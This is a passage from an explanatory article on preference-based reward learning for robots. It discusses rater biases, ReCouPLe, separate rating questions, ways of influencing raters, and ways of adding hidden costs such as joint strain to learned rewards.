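For the runner with hidden joint strain, giving the gauge too much weight would do less harm than giving it too little. If raters count strain at $k$ times its true weight, the learned reward is $v - 0.2k\,v^2$, which is highest at a speed of $2.5/k$.

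| Weight that raters give strain | Speed the robot learns | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| Half the true cost | 5 | 0 |
| The true cost | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Twice the true cost | 1.25 | 0.94 |
| Five times the true cost | 0.5 | 0.45 |

Mistakes may matter more in other tasks. For example, a gripper that learns to avoid all force will never lift anything. Designers also have to know which quantity is missing before they can display it.

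### Asking raters for a reason

Hwang and colleagues address a different cause, in which the labels are right but the reward model learns to predict them from the wrong feature. Their method, ReCouPLe, adds a reason to each label.

A neural network turns each clip into a list of numbers, $\phi$. A language model, which training leaves unchanged, turns the task description into another list, $\theta$, and the reason into a third, $\psi$. The clip's reward is the inner product $\phi \cdot \theta$. ReCouPLe then splits $\phi$ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder:

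$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\psi \cdot \psi}\,\psi \qquad\qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}$$

The two parts contribute $r_{\parallel} = \phi_{\parallel} \cdot \theta$ and $r_{\perp} = \phi_{\perp} \cdot \theta$ to the reward. Training applies the Bradley-Terry loss to $r_{\parallel}$ alone, so the stated reason has to account for the rater's choice. A second loss penalises any difference in $r_{\perp}$ between the two clips. A looser version requires only that $r_{\parallel}$ differ more than $r_{\perp}$ does. A third term stops $r_{\parallel}$ from making up the whole reward.

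As a simplified example, suppose $\phi$ contains just size and redness. The clip with the large red cube has $\phi = (3, 2)$, the one with the small blue cube has $(1, 0)$, and $\theta = (1, 1)$. The first clip scores 4 points higher, and half of that difference comes from colour. Ordinary training does not penalise the colour half. If the rater's reason points along the size axis, ReCouPLe adds a penalty of $(2 - 0)^2 = 4$ for the colour difference, and training shrinks that difference.

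Hwang and colleagues compared ReCouPLe with a standard reward model given no reasons and with a simpler method that used reasons in an extra loss but did not split the reward. Each model learned all four of the earlier cube tasks from images. The table shows each model's accuracy with the colours swapped, and the ReCouPLe results are for its stricter version.

| Task | No reasons | Reasons in an extra loss | ReCouPLe |
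|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 53.3% | 80.7% | 96.0% |
| Push | 86.7% | 96.7% | 100% |
| Place | 83.3% | 94.7% | 100% |
| Pull | 58.7% | 83.3% | 98.0% |

The gains were smaller when the reward model received the state of the scene instead of images. Accuracy on picking rose from 70.7% to 77.3%, but accuracy on pulling fell from 90.7% to 86.0%. Reward models trained on three tasks were also tested on a fourth, where accuracy was 54.7% without reasons and 66.3% with ReCouPLe.

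Raters may not need to explain every answer. When the model learned two of the cube tasks from the state of the scene, its accuracy on picking was 82.0% with a reason for every pair and 78.3% with reasons for a quarter of the pairs. But a program wrote all the labels and reasons in these experiments, so the reasons always matched the labels. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that people's reasons may be noisy or costly to collect.

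### When the real reason is the cue

If a rater prefers the faster robot and gives speed as the reason, ReCouPLe ties the reward more firmly to speed, though the designers can at least read the reason and object to it. A mistaken reason could do more damage. If the rater picks a fast failure over a slow success and says that the robot "did the job better", training has to give the failure a higher score for job quality, which distorts the feature the designers want the reward model to learn.

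People often can't say what drove their choice. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose the better of two chatbot answers and then justify the choice. In 200 trials, the justification page secretly showed the answer they had rejected. Participants failed to report the swap in 91% of these trials, and some defended the rejected answer using details from it. Wu also describes an experiment in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position.

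Neither experiment involved robots, and people may notice more easily that they favor the faster of two robots than that they favor the stockings on the right. Still, designers should expect the reasons raters give to correct the reward model's mistakes more reliably than the raters' own.

### Letting raters say "can't tell"

In *DAPPER* (2025), people called about 60% of the most similar pairs of robot behaviours indistinguishable. When they chose, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of similarity. Requiring a choice for every pair would probably have added many guesses.

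In *CLARIFY* (2025), however, skipping unclear pairs made a standard method perform worse, and a method that selected clearer pairs did best on most tasks. But selecting clear pairs could hide a problem, because the pairs that raters can't judge may be the ones where force or contact matters.

If raters have only one "can't tell" button, they may press it because two robots perform equally well or because the camera angle hides the difference. Designers could offer "equally good" and "I can't see enough" as separate answers and treat many of the latter as a sign that raters need another view. But this works only if raters realise that something is missing. Someone who judges the runner by speed can see its speed, so they have no reason to choose "I can't see enough".

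### Separate questions for separate qualities

A single question about which robot is better also forces raters to weigh one fault against another. In the toast task that Torne and colleagues used, one robot might pick up the toast with its fingers, which is unhygienic, while another uses the spatula but drops the toast. The raters compared the robots on each quality separately and could name the qualities themselves. For this task, they gave 1,477 answers about 295 pairs of recordings, using 41 names for the qualities.

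Across four tasks on a physical robot, with 20 attempts per method on each, this approach outperformed the next best method by an average of 38 percentage points. Collecting labels was also about 50% faster per answer, because raters watched each pair once and answered several questions about it. The advantage was less clear in one simulated task, rearranging objects, where success was 84% with separate questions and 79% with the same number of answers to a single question. That difference is well within the margin of error.

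When raters are asked about speed separately, they have less need to express it through an overall verdict. They might still judge carefulness by speed, which the experiments didn't test. Raters are also unlikely to name a quality that the video doesn't show, so designers themselves have to add questions about force and give raters a way to answer them.

Combining different kinds of judgment mattered even more for a robot that peeled fruit and vegetables with a knife. In *How to Peel with a Knife* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), one expert rated the thickness of the peel every half second, as seen from cameras on the robot's wrist, and gave each finished peel an overall score from 0 to 9 for its appearance. The researchers used these ratings to refine a policy that had learned from demonstrations.

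| Ratings used to refine the policy | Success on apples | Success on potatoes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 80% |
| Thickness only | 40% | 60% |
| Overall score only | 0% | 60% |
| Both | 100% | 100% |

Each figure comes from only five trials, so most of the differences could be due to chance, but the gap between 0% and 100% on apples is too large for that. Even though the rater was an expert, an overall impression evidently left out something the robot needed to learn.

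### Teaching raters and rewording the question

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tested three interventions meant to make people answer the way the learning algorithm assumes. The interventions were showing participants partial return and regret, teaching them to judge by one of these quantities, and changing the wording of the question. Participants learned the rewards of a delivery game and then compared routes in it.

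The researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage raters to judge by partial return, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage them to judge by regret. The control question was "Which path do you prefer?"

The researchers also tested a version of the game with tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place. A good decision could then have an unlucky result, so they added a third target, the change in expected return, which counts where the vehicle actually ends up. The question for this target was "Which path do you prefer to start with?"

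| Intervention | Target | Participants | Shift in answers towards the target | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity | Partial return | 39 | Significant | Better |
| Display the quantity | Regret | 43 | Significant | Better |
| Teach it, same game | Partial return | 10 | Significant | Worse |
| Teach it, same game | Regret | 10 | Significant | Better |
| Teach it, then use a new game | Partial return | 10 | Significant | Better |
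| Teach it, then use a new game | Regret | 10 | None | Better |
| Reword the question | Partial return | 9 | Small but significant | Better |
| Reword the question | Regret | 9 | Not significant | Better |
| Reword it, game with tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 | Not significant | Better |
| Reword it, game with tunnels | Regret | 10 | Not significant | Mixed |

Displaying or teaching a quantity had clear effects within the same game, while rewording the question had at most a small effect. As a side effect, the wording for the change in expected return moved answers significantly towards regret. The researchers suspect that calculating regret and then learning a new game tired participants out. But the control group in the new game already judged largely by regret, which left little room for improvement. With 9 or 10 people in most groups, the study could also have missed modest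 effects.

Raters whose choices fit the algorithm's formula better don't necessarily serve the intended goal better. For example, someone who follows the question about immediate outcomes should prefer the car speeding towards a wall if the clip ends before the crash. Because everyone knew the game's rewards, these experiments also don't show whether training helps people judge what they can't see.

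Designers could teach the runner's raters how strain depends on speed, but they would first have to know that relationship and then describe it correctly. Shaheen and colleagues found that a false description can shift feedback too.

### Adding what raters miss to the reward

Designers who can measure a hidden quantity don't have to ask raters about it. They can subtract a penalty from the learned reward:

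$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{learned}} - \lambda\, c$$

where $c$ is the measured quantity, such as squared torque, and $\lambda$ is its price. Setting the price is the hard part. If the runner's designers charge only half the true cost of strain, it still speeds up to 5, where its intended reward is 0. The learned reward also has no natural scale, so a price that suits one reward model may be wrong after the next round of fitting. And if raters already mark down jerky movement, the penalty may count some of the strain twice.

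A fixed limit may be easier to choose than a penalty, because engineers often know how much torque a motor can withstand. *Robot Learning with Visual Predicted Force* uses a related approach. Its policy proposes several actions, each with a predicted force, and the system chooses among them using a target force, which the researchers pick from the forces in the task's demonstrations.

In *Residual Reward Models*, the designers' knowledge enters before the labels do, as a prior reward $r_0$ to which the system adds the learned correction $r'$:

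$$\hat{r} = r_0 + r'$$

The prior can be a hand-written formula, a program from a language model or a reward learned from demonstrations. It doesn't have to be complete. In two tasks, agents trained on the prior alone succeeded at most 60% of the time, while those with the correction reached 100%.

The prior also protected against random mistakes. In a button-pressing task with 10% of the labels wrong, success was 16% without a prior and 99% with a hand-written one. With 15% wrong, success was 2% without the prior and 46% with it. On a physical arm that had to pick up a block and carry it to a target, policies trained in simulation never succeeded without a prior and succeeded in 95% of attempts with one. All these tests used labels generated by a program, so they provide no evidence about raters who consistently favour speed.

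Such raters could still override a torque penalty in $r_0$, although the correction can't exceed 1 point per step in either direction. Penalties for things that raters can't see should therefore stay outside the sum, where labels can't change them. Guesses about behavior that raters can see, such as whether the hand should approach the object, should go in $r_0$ so that labels can correct them.

Demonstrations require the least explicit knowledge, because the designers don't have to name the hidden quantity. Lin and colleagues froze the peeling policy learned from demonstrations and trained a second network to make small adjustments to its actions. Like the limits on how far a policy can move from a reference policy, this kept the robot close to behaviour that already worked. Policies trained from scratch on the same data and ratings failed in every trial.

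However, the demonstrators need to have handled the hidden quantity well. Lin and colleagues' operators steered the arm with a device that gave no force feedback, but they could see when the knife cut too deep. An operator may strain a gearbox without seeing anything wrong, and a robot that copies the movement will strain its gearbox too.
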